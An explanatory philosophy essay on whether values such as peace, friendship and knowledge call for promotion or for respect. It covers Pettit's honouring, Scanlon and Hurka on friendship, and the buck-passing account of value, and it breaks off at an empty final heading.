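# Respecting Value and Promoting Value: Scanlon, Raz and Anderson

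## What is the difference between promoting a value and respecting it?

On one long-standing view, to recognise that something such as friendship, knowledge or beauty is valuable is to see a reason to bring about more of it. If knowledge is good, for example, anyone who can add to it has some reason to do so. The American moral philosopher T. M. Scanlon, the Israeli philosopher of law and morality Joseph Raz, and the American moral and political philosopher Elizabeth Anderson oppose this view. They accept that people often have reason to produce more of what is good, but deny that this is the only fitting response to value. They hold that respect, care, admiration or taking part in a valuable activity is often more basic.

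A reason, in this debate, is a consideration that counts in favour of an action or an attitude. The fact that a bridge is unsafe is a reason to stay off it, and a friend's generosity is a reason for gratitude. A state of affairs is a way things are or could be. "Ann is happy" describes a state of affairs, whereas Ann is a person. The distinction matters because the only actions we can take towards a state of affairs are to bring it about, keep it going or prevent it, whereas we can also thank Ann, listen to her or insult her.

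### Two people who value peace

Suppose Harold and Edith both value peace. Their country is about to enter a war that, on the best evidence, will prevent two later wars of similar size. Harold refuses to fight because fighting itself violates the peace he values. Edith hates war as much as he does, but she enlists because one war is better than two.

Edith promotes peace by acting to increase or preserve it in the world as a whole. Harold respects peace by treating it in a way that fits its value, above all by not violating it himself, even though a violation would produce more peace elsewhere.

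The usual form of the contrast comes from Philip Pettit's *Consequentialism* (1991), which uses "honouring" for the response that Harold's case illustrates and that is here called respect. Pettit applied the contrast to governments as well as individuals. For example, a liberal government might face a movement that wants to restore authoritarian rule and has a real chance of success. The government could honour liberty by letting the movement organise, or promote liberty by banning the movement. Consequentialism is the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. In Pettit's terms, it is the view that the proper response to whatever an agent values is to promote it, and to honour it only so far as honouring it helps to promote it.

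The example of peace comes from Pettit (2000), whose *Non-Consequentialism and Universalizability* compares two kinds of pacifist, one who will not use violence even if refusing leaves more violence in the world, and one who would wage a war to end all wars. In practice the two often agree. Quakers and the philosopher Bertrand Russell both opposed the First World War, and disagreed only about the Second. The word "pacifist" tends to suggest the first kind. Some people who called themselves pacifists during the First World War supported it as a means to peace, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a perverse use of the idea.

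To promote a value under uncertainty, Pettit borrows a standard method from decision theory, which multiplies the value of each possible outcome of an option by its probability and adds up the results. Suppose that the country's choice is Edith's, that the three wars would be equally bad, and that fighting now has a probability *p* of preventing both later wars and otherwise prevents neither. Staying out means two wars, while going in means an expected 1 + 2(1 − *p*) wars, which is less than two whenever *p* is greater than one half. Edith should therefore fight if *p* is 0.8, which gives 1.4 expected wars, but not if *p* is 0.4, which gives 2.2. Harold's refusal to fight does not depend on this calculation, though he need not be an absolutist and might agree to fight if the stakes were high enough.

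Edith can promote peace without calculating the consequences of every act. Consequentialism is a view about what makes acts right, and as Pettit points out, it leaves open which decision-making habits people should develop. Calculating every time may produce worse results than keeping to a rule. If a firm personal rule against violence would lead to less violence overall, Edith has every reason to adopt one. She and Harold might then behave alike for years, but they would still differ over what justifies the rule, because hers would lose its justification if a different policy did more for peace.

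### The teleological account of value

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon argues against a view he calls "teleological", from the Greek word for an end or goal. Hurka's reply, *Value and Friendship* (2006), states the view as the claims that only states of affairs have value and that the only response value demands is promotion. Promotion includes both bringing a good state about and keeping it in existence.

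The claims support each other. A person who admires a painting would ordinarily say that the painting is valuable. On the teleological account, this must be shorthand for saying that some fact about the painting is valuable, perhaps that it exists or that somebody enjoys it. If the value belongs to a fact, there is little to do about it except make sure that the fact obtains. This does not quite prove the second claim, since being glad is also a response to a fact, and someone can be glad that Ann is happy without doing anything to bring it about. But it explains why people who hold the first claim have tended to find the second obvious.

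This account is broader than consequentialism. Impartial consequentialists, who count everyone's good equally, presuppose it, but as Hurka explains, a person can also accept it without being that kind of consequentialist, in either of two ways.

One option for the teleological account is to allow agent-relative value, which is value that differs with the point of view. My friend's happiness may count for more from my point of view than from yours. Christine Korsgaard contrasts two principles. If every agent has a reason to promote her own happiness, then I have a reason to promote mine and you have a reason to promote yours, but this gives neither of us a reason to help the other. If every agent has a reason to promote any person's happiness, then we each have a reason to promote both. Egoists accept only principles of the first kind. A parent who saves her own child before two strangers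 may also be acting on agent-relative value. If so, she is promoting what is best from her point of view, and her choice fits the teleological account even though it is partial.

The other way is to accept constraints. A constraint is a requirement not to do something even to prevent more acts of the same kind, such as a ban on killing one innocent person to stop five killings. A defender of the teleological account can accept such bans if they do not come from value. McNaughton and Rawling argue for something like this in *On Defending Deontology*. They follow W. D. Ross, an Oxford philosopher of the early twentieth century, in treating the right as independent of the good. On this view, the wrongness of killing is separate from the value of life, so any reasons that value gives us could still all be reasons to promote it.

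Other philosophers derive the same ban from the value of life itself. According to Hurka's *Value Theory*, they reason that because life has intrinsic value, there is a duty to promote and preserve it and a separate, stronger duty not to destroy it. They treat the good "as something to be respected rather than simply brought about", which the teleological account excludes. So two people might agree about every possible case of killing, yet one might accept the teleological account and the other reject it, because they disagree about where the ban comes from.

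For that reason, Harold's refusal does not refute the teleological account. A defender can say that Harold is obeying a rule against killing, and that the value of peace, taken alone, still favours Edith's choice. A counterexample would be a value that nobody could properly understand while treating it mainly as something to increase. Scanlon believed friendship was such a value.

### Why promotion came to seem the natural response

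The classic statement of the promoting view is *Principia Ethica* (1903), by the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore. To call an action obligatory, Moore wrote, is to assert that "more good or less evil will exist in the world" if someone does it than if they do anything else. In the chapter *Ethics in Relation to Conduct*, he concluded that moral laws are "merely statements that certain kinds of actions will have good effects". He contrasted this with the common belief that the right and the useful can conflict. If Moore's definition is correct, Harold would contradict himself by saying both that he ought to refuse and that refusing will leave the world worse.

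According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005), Moore abandoned this definition after Russell turned one of Moore's own arguments against it. Moore had argued that "good" cannot mean "pleasant", because "pleasure is good" would then mean only "pleasure is pleasure", and it plainly means more. Russell replied that if "ought" meant "will produce the most good", the claim that people ought to do what will produce the most good would be just as empty. In *Ethics* (1912), Moore instead treated the principle as a substantive truth and called it self-evident. But a substantive principle needs a defence against its rivals, and the only rival Moore seems to have considered was an absolute morality like Kant's, in which some acts are wrong whatever follows. He did not examine the more moderate position, later developed by Ross and C. D. Broad, that a prohibition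 can outweigh good results and yet give way when enough is at stake.

Moore's account of goodness outlasted his definition of duty. He took goodness to be a simple property that cannot be broken down into others, and he ascribed it only to states of affairs, never to persons or objects. To find out whether a state was good in itself, he asked whether a universe containing only that state would be good. He also denied that a state could be good from one point of view and not from another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares goodness in this sense to squareness, since a thing cannot be square for one person and not for another. If goodness is like that, everyone has the same reason to promote it.

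Moore thought the greatest goods were personal affection and the enjoyment of beauty. In 1903 he also held that beauty has some value even if no one sees it. He asked readers to imagine a beautiful world and an ugly one, both without minds, and judged that it was better for the beautiful one to exist. He later backed away from this view. He also thought that admiring something good is itself good. On his theory, a person who has reason to admire a good thing therefore has a further good to promote, which is the state of affairs in which they admire it.

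In *Understanding Good of a Kind and Good for in Terms of Reasons*, Scanlon (2023) offers two possible explanations for why so many philosophers found this structure natural. Philosophers have mostly discussed goodness while giving accounts of morality, and Moore, whom Scanlon quotes as an example, took morality to be concerned solely with producing the best consequences. Someone who comes to the subject by asking "What makes an act right?" will be interested in goodness as a possible product of action, and will overlook other ways it might matter, such as in determining what deserves praise or emulation.

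Scanlon's other explanation is the influence of hedonism, the theory that only pleasure is good in itself and only pain is bad. Pleasure suits the promoting view. As Hurka notes, pleasures vary in number, length and strength, and a hedonist prefers more of each. It is also hard to say what one should do about a pleasant sensation besides have it or give it to someone else. Pettit did find a way to honour happiness, which is to refuse to make anyone unhappy directly, even when causing that unhappiness would raise total happiness. Scanlon suggests that philosophers who gave up hedonism still assumed that the correct theory of value would have the same structure.

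Moore fits that suggestion. He thought pleasure on its own had little or no value and replaced it with friendship and art, but he still treated these as things to have more of. The history of consequentialism also supports the suggestion. In *Direct Consequentialism Unlimited*, Pettit describes consequentialism as a mid-twentieth-century generalisation of utilitarianism, the theory of Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill on which acts are right because they promote happiness. Consequentialists recognised goods besides happiness but still held that goods are to be promoted. This way of thinking about value persists. Scanlon cites Donald Regan, who characterises "good" as the most fundamental "to-be-promotedness" property.

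Scanlon's history removes the impression that promotion needs no defence because it is simply what "good" means. It does not show that the promoting view is false. Scanlon presents his explanations as possibilities that occur to him, and people can come to a true belief by accident. Pettit also defends promotion on its merits, chiefly its simplicity.

### What "respect" covers

To respect a value, in the sense contrasted with promoting it, is to treat whatever has the value in ways fitting to it, above all by not destroying or degrading it, even where destroying it would produce more of the value elsewhere. This sense is wider than deference or esteem, and wider than Pettit's honouring, which he explains as instantiating a pattern in one's own behaviour or relationships. His explanation works for peace, honesty and loyalty, which a person's conduct can exemplify, but not for a canyon, which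 a person can respect by declining to dam it. By 2000 Pettit himself doubted that everything a consequentialist might want to promote could also be a pattern for people to instantiate, and his examples of what a consequentialist might promote included the preservation of uninhabited wildernesses.

Even this wide sense leaves out many ways of responding to value. Scanlon lists admiring valuable things, emulating them, taking pleasure in them and interacting with them, alongside promoting and preserving them. Anderson uses "respect" more narrowly, for one of several ways of valuing, which also include love and admiration. In her view, a parent's love for a child and a reader's admiration for a poet are ways of valuing but not kinds of respect.

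If excellence calls only for promotion, the possibility of beings more excellent than humans is a reason to create them. As far as value is concerned, a large enough gain in excellence would then make up for the loss of humanity, much as successionists, who would accept or welcome humanity's replacement by superior AI, suppose. But if excellence also calls for respect, people could fully recognise how excellent such beings would be and still see the value of existing humans as a reason against replacing them, one that no amount of extra excellence automatically outweighs.

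## Does friendship show that some value is not mainly for promoting?

Scanlon gives friendship and scientific knowledge as two examples of values that do not fit the teleological account. He gives more weight to friendship. Hurka thinks this choice is appropriate because Moore ranked friendship among the greatest goods and still held that we should respond to it by promoting it. Scanlon grants that the account is plausible for pleasure and pain. But he thinks a good life contains other things besides pleasant feelings, and that valuing those things involves more than wanting them to exist.

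### The betrayed friend

Suppose Ruth values friendship and has a friend, Leo. Scanlon accepts that she has some reasons to promote friendship, by keeping up her present friendships, forming new ones and perhaps encouraging friendships among other people. But "first and foremost", he says, she will see reasons to do "those things that are involved in being a good friend", such as being loyal to Leo, caring about his interests and spending time with him. If Leo is in hospital, she has reason to visit him, and she need not think about how many friendships there are in the world.

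Scanlon starts from Ruth's reasons because of his view of what value is. In a passage quoted by Adams (2001) in *Scanlon's Contractualism*, he says that to call friendship valuable is to say that it is "properly valued", meaning that the reasons recognised by people who value it are good reasons. So to find out what kind of value friendship has, we should ask what someone who values it thinks she has reason to do.

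The two kinds of reason can conflict. Ruth might make several new friends by betraying Leo, perhaps by passing his secrets to a group that wants to hear them. Or her betrayal might lead other people to have more friends. Scanlon says we would not take either betrayal to show how much Ruth valued friendship. He concludes that her reasons to be a good friend take priority over her reasons to promote friendship. If friendship were mainly a value to promote, betraying Leo could show devotion to friendship, much as Edith's enlistment shows her devotion to peace.

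Scanlon needs to claim that Ruth has misunderstood the value of friendship itself, not just that the betrayal is wrong, because a defender of the teleological account can attribute the wrongness to a separate constraint, as in Harold's case. Thomas Nagel, an American philosopher who reviewed the book in 1999, reads the example this way and connects it with Scanlon's theory of right and wrong. On that theory, we show that we appreciate the value of persons by treating each of them in ways we could justify to them, not by promoting a collective good in which a majority's interests may outweigh a minority's.

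Suikkanen (2004), in *Reasons and Value*, adds that trying to maximise friendship would defeat itself. Someone who kept calculating whether to keep or replace old friends would be a poor friend, and might end up with no friends. This argument is weaker than Scanlon's, because if calculating leads to fewer friendships, a person who wants to promote friendship has a good reason to stop calculating, just as Edith might promote peace by keeping to a rule. Suikkanen's better point is that someone who calculates in this way doesn't understand friendship well enough to grasp the rewards of keeping a friend, and that would be true even if the calculations came out well.

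Scanlon's other example can take a similar form. A chemist who values scientific knowledge has reason to add to it, but also to test her own results honestly and to try to understand other people's. Suppose that by fabricating one striking result she could attract money for ten laboratories, whose sound discoveries would far outnumber her false one. Few people would say that the fabrication showed how much she valued science. The example is less persuasive than Ruth's, though, because so much of the point of science is to make discoveries, which people can use and build on whoever made them. It is easier to believe that the chemist has broken a separate rule against fraud than that she has misunderstood what makes science valuable.

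### Hurka's account of friendship

Hurka accepts most of what Scanlon says about how friends behave, but argues that the teleological account can explain it. He begins with Moore, who described friendship as admiring another person's good qualities but had only one in mind, the friend's appreciation of beauty. Hurka jokes that, on this view, there would be no better way to declare love than to praise the other person's eye for paintings. In his own version, friends desire, pursue and take pleasure in every part of each other's good, including knowledge, achievement, virtue and happiness, and have matching negative attitudes to whatever is bad in each other's lives.

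On this view friendship is a higher-level good, one that consists of fitting attitudes to other goods and evils. Friends also enjoy each other's company, as Scanlon says, but Hurka thinks this is less central. Two people can like spending time together because they find each other funny, without caring about each other.

Moore had trouble explaining why Ruth should care more about Leo than about a stranger. Because he rejected agent-relative value, he could only say that friends are people towards whom we have more of an attitude we ought to have equally towards everyone. Hurka accepts agent-relative value, as Scanlon allows defenders of the teleological account to do. On Hurka's view, Leo's happiness is worth more from Ruth's point of view than a stranger's, so it is fitting for her to care about it more.

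Hurka traces the extra value to her shared history with Leo, in which they have done good to each other or to outsiders, and perhaps suffered together. The extra value cannot come from the fact that Leo is her friend, because on Hurka's account being friends partly consists in caring more about each other, and the explanation would be circular. The appeal to shared history also explains why two people who had only read about each other in a newspaper would not be friends, even if each cared more about the other's good than about anyone else's.

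Finally, Hurka claims that an attitude is always worth less than its object. Moore believed this about compassion. If one person is in pain and another feels compassion for them, that is worse than if there were neither pain nor compassion. Otherwise, letting people suffer so that others could pity them could be an improvement. Similarly, if we could prevent either a victim's pain or the torturer's enjoyment of it, we should prevent the pain. In Ruth's case, her desire that Leo succeed is worth less than his success. Hurka compares each attitude only with its own object, so a lifetime of concern for Leo could still be worth far more than one pleasant afternoon of his.

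This claim lets Hurka agree with Scanlon that being a good friend matters more than promoting friendship. At the end of *A Tale of Two Cities*, Sydney Carton goes to the guillotine in place of the man Lucie loves, giving up any future love for her to make her happy. On Hurka's account, Carton acts heroically because he prefers the greater good of her happiness to the lesser good of his own love for that happiness.

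### What the betrayal costs

To illustrate how the parts of Hurka's account combine, suppose a stranger's happiness is worth 10 from Ruth's point of view and Leo's is worth 30. Hurka suggests the value of an attitude might be a constant fraction of the value of its object, "say, one quarter". Ruth's concern for Leo's happiness is then worth 7.5, and one stranger's concern for another's happiness is worth 2.5. For simplicity, let each friendship count as a single attitude of this kind.

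If Ruth sacrifices Leo's happiness so that strangers can become friends, she loses 30 and gains 2.5 for each new friendship. Twelve friendships are worth exactly 30, so the gain exceeds the loss only if there are at least thirteen. Scanlon imagined a betrayal that produced "several" new friendships, and on these figures that betrayal is wrong on the teleological account too.

Scanlon's remark might instead concern a person who drops one friend for others, without lying to him or making him unhappy. If Ruth drops Leo, she loses her concern for him, which is worth 7.5. A new friendship has no history, so it starts at 2.5, and she would need more than three of them for the exchange to increase value. Hurka adds that a person's own fitting attitudes may count for more from her own point of view than other people's do, just as she should feel more shame at her own vices than regret at theirs.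 If this doubles the value of Ruth's attitudes, her friendship with Leo is worth 15 and each new friendship of her own is worth 5, so she would still need more than three to justify replacing him. But friendships among strangers are still worth 2.5 each, so more than six of those would be needed to justify dropping Leo.

These thresholds depend on what we count. If a friendship contains two attitudes, one on each side, then a friendship among strangers is worth 5 and six of them balance Leo's happiness. Friendships also tend to make people happier. If we count only one attitude per friendship, but each new friendship also gives one stranger happiness worth 10, the total gain is 12.5 and three friendships outweigh Leo's 30. Hurka could reply that this extra gain comes from promoting happiness, whereas Scanlon's example was about promoting friendship. That is a fair answer to Scanlon, but the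 combined gains would still outweigh Leo's happiness.

Leo has some further protection, because betrayal usually involves lying or cheating, and the teleological account can include constraints against both. Hurka points out that these constraints may be stronger between friends. It may be worse for Ruth to lie to Leo than to a stranger. Her special reluctance to lie to him is then another fitting attitude, and so another part of what makes their friendship good. The numbers above don't include these constraints, because a constraint is not an amount of good to be weighed against other amounts.

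Hurka admits that the priority of existing friends is "not absolute". People sometimes leave an unsatisfying relationship in the hope of a better one, and he thinks this can be reasonable if the expected improvement is large enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats whether it is permissible to "trade up" to a new friend as an important question about how friendship is justified. Hurka also says that Ruth may well pass up a slight increase in Leo's happiness if doing so will encourage valuable friendships among others. On the figures above, a favour that adds only 2 to Leo's happiness counts for less than one new friendship at 2.5. This seems right, since Leo would have little to complain about if Ruth skipped a drink with him to host a dinner where her lonely neighbours might meet.

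The same reasoning is harder to accept when the loss to Leo is serious. If Ruth ruins Leo's happiness and thirteen pairs of strangers become friends, the account implies that, constraints aside, she has responded correctly to the values involved. Scanlon's remark contains no exception for large numbers. In his later paper on goodness, he writes that loyalty to a friend may have to give way to justice or the public interest, but these are different values from friendship. On Hurka's account, enough friendship elsewhere could by itself outweigh what Ruth owes her friend. People who find that implausible have a reason to side with Scanlon, though intuitions about thirteen friendships are probably less reliable than intuitions about several.

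### Caring about Leo and caring about friendship

Hurka considers the complaint that his account breaks the link between valuing friendship and acting as a friend. On his account, Ruth has a reason to care about Leo's happiness and a separate, higher-level reason to value that caring. Scanlon instead describes her reasons to be loyal and concerned as part of what it is to value friendship. Hurka's account might seem to leave her with two unrelated projects, one for Leo's good and one for friendship.

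Hurka objects in turn that Scanlon's view would make friends self-indulgent, if he means that they must derive their reasons from valuing their friendship. When Ruth sees Leo in pain, she should mainly want the pain to stop. She may realise that she is acting as a friend, and even count this as an additional reason to help. But if her main thought were about her friendship, she would be lacking as a friend. Hurka compares her with a benevolent person who cares more about expressing his benevolence than about other people's happiness.

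Scanlon need not ask Ruth to think in this way. In his later discussion of loyalty, he says that a person who keeps a friend's secret at some risk to herself has a reason that depends on the other person being her friend. Ruth's version of this thought is about Leo and his relation to her, and she can have it without admiring her own conduct. Hurka needs her to have a similar thought, since he accepts that if she cares more about relieving Leo's pain than a stranger's, she must think of it as the pain of someone with whom she shares a certain history. Neither "he is my friend" nor "we have been through a lot together" is self-indulgent, so the charge of self-indulgence does not give Hurka's account an advantage.

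Hurka's other answer to the complaint is more successful. If friendship consists of fitting attitudes to another person, Ruth cannot value a friendship that she correctly believes she has without caring about Leo for his own sake, because the friendship would end if she stopped caring about him. Valuing friendship is therefore linked to caring about friends, but in the opposite direction from the one Hurka finds in some of Scanlon's remarks, since Leo's good comes first and the friendship gets its value from responding well to it.

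This order of explanation fits an example Scanlon gives elsewhere in his book, of a friend who would steal a kidney for you if you needed one. Scanlon thinks this should unnerve you, because such a friend does not recognise that people in general have a claim to their own organs. Yours are safe only because he happens to like you. A good friend respects you as a person as well as being fond of you. But if that respect is owed to everyone, friendship does not create it, and a theory of friendship has to rely on a separate account of it.

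### Friendships between strangers

Hurka says that the teleological account "may well be false", and describes a case that tests it more directly than Ruth's does. He considers only friendships among strangers, to remove agent-relative value from the example. Suppose someone could destroy one such friendship and thereby bring about several others. According to the teleological account, the value of friendship favours doing so. Some people will say that this is wrong because it fails to respond properly to the value of friendship, which in their view calls for respect as well as promotion.

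The example works only if nothing else explains why the act is wrong. If the person breaks up the friendship by spreading lies, a defender of the teleological account can say that the lies make it wrong. A better example is a warehouse manager who is entitled to arrange the shifts, and who deceives nobody and breaks no promise in doing so. Two workers have become friends because they work the same nights. If she moves one of them, their friendship will lapse, but three equally good friendships will form on the new rota. Does the existing friendship give her a reason against the change that the three new ones do not simply outweigh?

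Many people would feel some reluctance to make the change, but probably much less than they feel about betraying Leo. Much of the force of Scanlon's example therefore seems to come from the betrayal and from Ruth's own tie to Leo, both of which Hurka can accommodate. The remaining reluctance reflects a feeling that an existing friendship matters beyond its contribution to a total, which other friendships could match. Respect explains that feeling directly. A defender of promotion could try to explain it by the pain of losing a friend, or by how often predictions about new friendships are wrong, but in this case, by stipulation, the new friendships will form and be just as good.

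On one view, we have a stronger reason not to destroy life than to promote it. Hurka also finds it attractive to extend this view to other goods. If knowledge is valuable, we have some reason to share useful information and a stronger reason not to lie. If free choice is valuable, we have some reason to give people more options and a stronger reason not to take options away through coercion. This theory gives these constraints a common source, which Ross's approach does not. It also explains why lying to a friend is worse than lying to a stranger, since a friend's knowledge has more value from one's own point of view. The theory makes Scanlon's example of science look stronger than it did at first. On this theory, a chemist who fabricates a result does wrong by damaging the very thing she is trying to increase.

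Even so, Hurka denies that friendship can help us choose between the theories. If the only fitting response to happiness and knowledge is to promote them, then being a friend means wanting to promote them in a friend's life, perhaps while observing some independent constraints. If those goods also call for respect, then being a friend includes respecting them. How we describe friendship therefore depends on what we already believe about these underlying goods. Hurka also asks what basis there could be for saying that friendship alone calls for respect while the underlying goods call only for promotion.

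Hurka's argument shows that the value of friendship depends on other values, but that does not mean we must understand those values first. Doctors can learn about a disease from its symptoms, even though the disease causes the symptoms. Similarly, people may be more certain of what a good friend would do than of any general theory of happiness or knowledge, and could reasonably revise the theory to fit. The argument also relies on friendship being a higher-level good. A person who thinks that the shared life of two friends has value of its own, beyond their attitudes to each other's good, can answer Hurka's question about the basis for respecting it.

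If Hurka is right about friendship, the dispute moves to the values that friends respond to, including the value of the friend as a person. Scanlon thinks that appreciating the value of human life is "primarily a matter of seeing human lives as something to be respected". Adams also rejects a purely teleological account, but finds Scanlon's view a little one-sided. The value of human life is surely among people's reasons for having children, and what parents owe their children contributes little or nothing to those reasons.

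## Does Scanlon's buck-passing account rule out the promoting view?

Scanlon's remarks about friendship draw on a general theory of what it is for anything to be valuable, which he calls the buck-passing account. He intended it as an alternative to the idea that goodness comes in amounts and that we have reason to promote whatever has more of it. But the account does not rule out the promoting view, because a person can accept all of it and still think that the only thing to do about value is to produce more of it. If it did rule out that view, the case against promoting would not have to rest on intuitions about Ruth and Leo. To exclude promotion as the sole response, Scanlon needs a separate claim, that we have reason to respond to value in several different ways.

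### What the account claims

On the buck-passing account, to be valuable is to have other properties that give reasons for certain responses. Väyrynen, in *Resisting the Buck-Passing Account of Value* (2006), quotes two of Scanlon's examples. If a resort is pleasant, that gives people reason to go there or tell their friends about it. If a discovery helps explain what causes cancer, that gives people reason to welcome it and support similar work. Someone who calls the resort good is saying that it has some properties like these, not naming a further property besides being pleasant.

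Scanlon also claims that goodness itself gives no reason. In *Buck-Passing Accounts of Value* (2009), Suikkanen imagines someone who explains why she values a resort by listing its quiet hotel, sandy beaches, sunny weather and restaurants. It would make little sense for her to add that one should value it because it is good. The account is called "buck-passing" because it passes the job of giving reasons from goodness to more specific properties.

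Scanlon had two grounds for the buck-passing account. First, good things are so varied that they don't seem to share a single property that gives us our reasons. Second, it is hard to see how a property as abstract as goodness could be a reason for anything, whereas it is obvious why someone would care that a resort is pleasant. The first argument is weaker than it looks because, as Väyrynen notes, if hedonism were true, all good things would share one reason-giving property, pleasure, and the buck-passing account could still be correct.

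A person can accept the definition of value without accepting that goodness gives no reason. Suppose a friend whose taste I trust tells me only that a novel is good. I now know that the novel has some properties that give people reason to read it, though I don't know what they are. It is natural to think that this fact is itself a reason for me to read the novel, and according to the definition, this fact is the novel's goodness. Väyrynen points out that the definition leaves open whether goodness gives a reason. A person can also agree with Scanlon that pleasantness and similar properties provide all the reasons, but hold that goodness is a distinct property that always accompanies them.

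Derek Parfit accepted the definition and revised the other claim. If one medicine is the best, he thought, that is a reason to take it, but the reason gets all its force from whatever makes the medicine best. It would be odd to count its being the safest, the most effective and the best as three reasons to take it. In a chapter of Kirchin's *Reading Parfit* (2017), Philip Stratton-Lake replies that these are three distinct facts, so Parfit should accept that there are three reasons and deny only that the third adds any weight. If safety counts for 3 and effectiveness for 5, the case for the medicine comes to 8 whether or not we include the fact that it is the best. But then Parfit must give up the plausible principle that two reasons together always make a stronger case than either one alone.

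### The hammer and the gift

Scanlon's later example also limits the claim that goodness gives no reason. A carpenter who needs a hammer has reason to choose a good one. Her reasons are that it has the right weight and balance, and a smooth handle that will not give her blisters. The fact that a carpenter should want these properties is not a further reason.

Suppose her friend is choosing her a present. He has no nails to drive, so the hammer's balance is of no use to him. But he has reason to choose something she has reason to want, and a good hammer has the properties she has reason to want in a hammer. So the fact that it is a good hammer is a reason for him to buy it. According to Scanlon, whether this sort of goodness is itself a reason for a person depends on how that person's own reasons are related to the reasons by which we judge things of that kind.

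Neither the carpenter nor her friend has any reason to increase the number of good hammers in the world. Scanlon says that the fact that something is good of its kind leaves open whether anyone has reason to choose, prefer or promote it. He quotes the American political philosopher John Rawls's observation that we can call someone a good spy or assassin without approving of his skills. In these cases "good" clearly does not mean "to be promoted". But they are only a weak objection to the teleological account, because Moore and his successors were concerned with what is good in itself and never supposed that a good assassin was good in that sense.

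### Why a buck-passer can still promote

Edith and Harold could both accept the buck-passing account. They could agree that peace is good because people at peace can raise their children and plan their lives without fear of a violent death, and that the goodness of peace adds nothing to these reasons. Edith would take these facts as reasons to bring about as much peace as possible, while Harold would take them as reasons not to make war himself. According to the account, valuable things have properties that give reasons for responses, but it leaves open which responses those are.

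Jonas Olson, in *Buck-Passing and the Consequentialism/Deontology Distinction* (2007), distinguishes two versions of the buck-passing account. In the first, a thing is valuable if it has properties that give reasons to promote it. In the second, which Scanlon holds, the reasons may also be to admire, cherish, protect or respect it. The first is a version of the promoting view.

Scanlon comes close to granting this. Donald Regan describes goodness as the most fundamental "to-be-promotedness" property, which might mean only that good things are to be promoted for other reasons, such as that they are pleasant. If so, Scanlon says, his account may not really differ from the view he means to reject. He decides that Regan means something else, because Regan uses impartial goodness to explain why we have reason to care about other people's lives. On a buck-passing reading, calling events in those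 lives impartially good would only mean that we have reason to care about them, so it could not explain why we have that reason. But this concerns how to interpret Regan, and the position Scanlon first considered is still coherent.

Someone can also reject the buck-passing account and still agree with Scanlon about friendship. Scanlon argued for his account partly by attacking the teleological alternative, on which value is a distinct property that we have reason to maximise. Suikkanen objects that someone who thinks value is a distinct property, and even that it gives us reasons, can still hold that we should protect some valuable things, such as long-lasting friendships, rather than maximise them. So if Ruth is wrong to betray Leo to gain several new friendships, this counts against treating friendship mainly as something to promote, but it does not support any particular theory of what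 value is.

The argument therefore depends on Scanlon's claim that value calls for several responses. This claim rules out the teleological account as Hurka states it, on which promotion is the only response that value demands. But consequentialists can accept a good deal of variety in responses. Olson imagines one who says that the Mona Lisa's existence is valuable because the painting itself is valuable, and who explains the painting's value by our reasons to cherish and protect it. It is hard to see what an opponent of consequentialism would reject in this view.

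Olson suggests that the disagreement appears when we consider a type of art rather than a single painting. Suppose two curators love Renaissance frescoes, and each could pay for the rescue of five neglected ones by letting one in her care decay. Each admires the fresco in her care and takes pleasure in it. One refuses the trade and is respecting Renaissance art, while the other accepts it and is promoting Renaissance art, because she is willing to sacrifice a particular work when more works of that type would survive as a result.

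A long list of fitting responses therefore does not settle what to do when they conflict. Someone can admire a fresco and still let it decay for the sake of five others, just as Ruth could go on admiring Leo while she passed on his secrets. The buck-passing account does not establish that preserving this fresco takes priority over having more frescoes. Showing that the first curator is wrong would require a further argument for that priority, like Scanlon's argument that being a good friend takes priority over increasing the number of friendships.

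### Dancy's charge

In *Should We Pass the Buck?* (2000), the British philosopher Jonathan Dancy argued that the buck-passing account settles the dispute too early, and in favour of consequentialism. He was concerned for deontologists, who deny that all our duties come from the value of acts or their results. Suppose Nina promised a dying neighbour that she would burn his diaries unread, and nobody will ever find out whether she does. Some deontologists would say that her promise gives her a reason to burn them even though there is nothing good about the act and nothing good will come of it.

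On the buck-passing account, to be valuable is to have reason-giving properties. Dancy took this to be an identity, so that anything with reason-giving properties is also valuable. On that reading, since burning the diaries would keep a promise, which is a reason to do it, burning them must be valuable after all. The same is true of every other duty. Dancy complained, in a passage Olson quotes, that the deontologist's view is then "ruled out in advance of any significant debate".

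Olson thinks Dancy is partly right. If deontologists are committed to denying any fixed connection between what is right and what is good, the buck-passing account does exclude their view. But Rawls defined a consequentialist theory as one that first defines the good independently of the right, and then defines the right as whatever maximises the good. By that definition, the account is instead biased against consequentialism, because buck-passers define the good in terms of reasons.

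The concession is also of little use to consequentialists. A. C. Ewing, a British philosopher who defended a similar account in 1947, saw that it had this implication and, according to Olson, was inclined to regard it as a Pyrrhic victory. Consequentialists usually want to work out what we ought to do from what is good, but on Ewing's account we have to work out what is good from what we ought to do. Suppose we ought not to kill one innocent person to save two others from being killed. A buck-passer who believes this will not add that it would be better if we did, because on the buck-passing account, calling an outcome better just means that we ought to choose or prefer it.

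So "we ought always to do what is best" becomes true by definition, and even someone who would never kill the one can accept it. Russell found the principle about as uninformative under Moore's early definition of "ought", although Moore defined duty in terms of goodness and Ewing defined goodness in terms of duty.

Scanlon had his own answer to Dancy, which the philosopher Roger Crisp reported from their correspondence. Scanlon meant to explain value in terms of only some kinds of reasons. He allowed that other reasons have nothing to do with value, and Nina's could be one of those. Olson doubts that Scanlon can separate the two kinds without reasoning in a circle. Suppose one act would be pleasant and another would keep a promise. If only the first reason makes an act good, something must distinguish it from the second. Scanlon cannot say that pleasantness is a good-making property and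 promise-keeping is not, because he would then be using the idea of goodness to explain goodness. Olson prefers to define value in terms of reasons in general and accept the consequences.

Olson proposes that consequentialists always settle what we ought to do by comparing the available options, whereas deontologists recognise at least one act, such as torturing babies, that is wrong whatever the alternatives are. He admits that this makes Ross a consequentialist if Ross accepts the buck-passing account, since Ross weighed every duty against the others. The same would be true of Harold if he is willing to fight when the stakes are high enough. That is strange, because Harold still refuses to start one war to prevent two. Olson's test classes people as deontologists only if they believe in absolute prohibitions, and many people who respect a value do not.

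Olson concludes that the account leaves somewhat less room for the dispute, but not so little that we should reject the account. He also holds that a formal theory of value should be as neutral as possible on disputed moral questions. Stratton-Lake likewise says that the account should have no substantive implications for theories of what we ought to do. Rowland's book-length defence of the account, *The Normative and the Evaluative* (2018), presents it as an account of what we are talking about when we call things good, not of which things are good. By this standard, showing that Edith was wrong would be a defect in the account.

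### The demon who wants admiration

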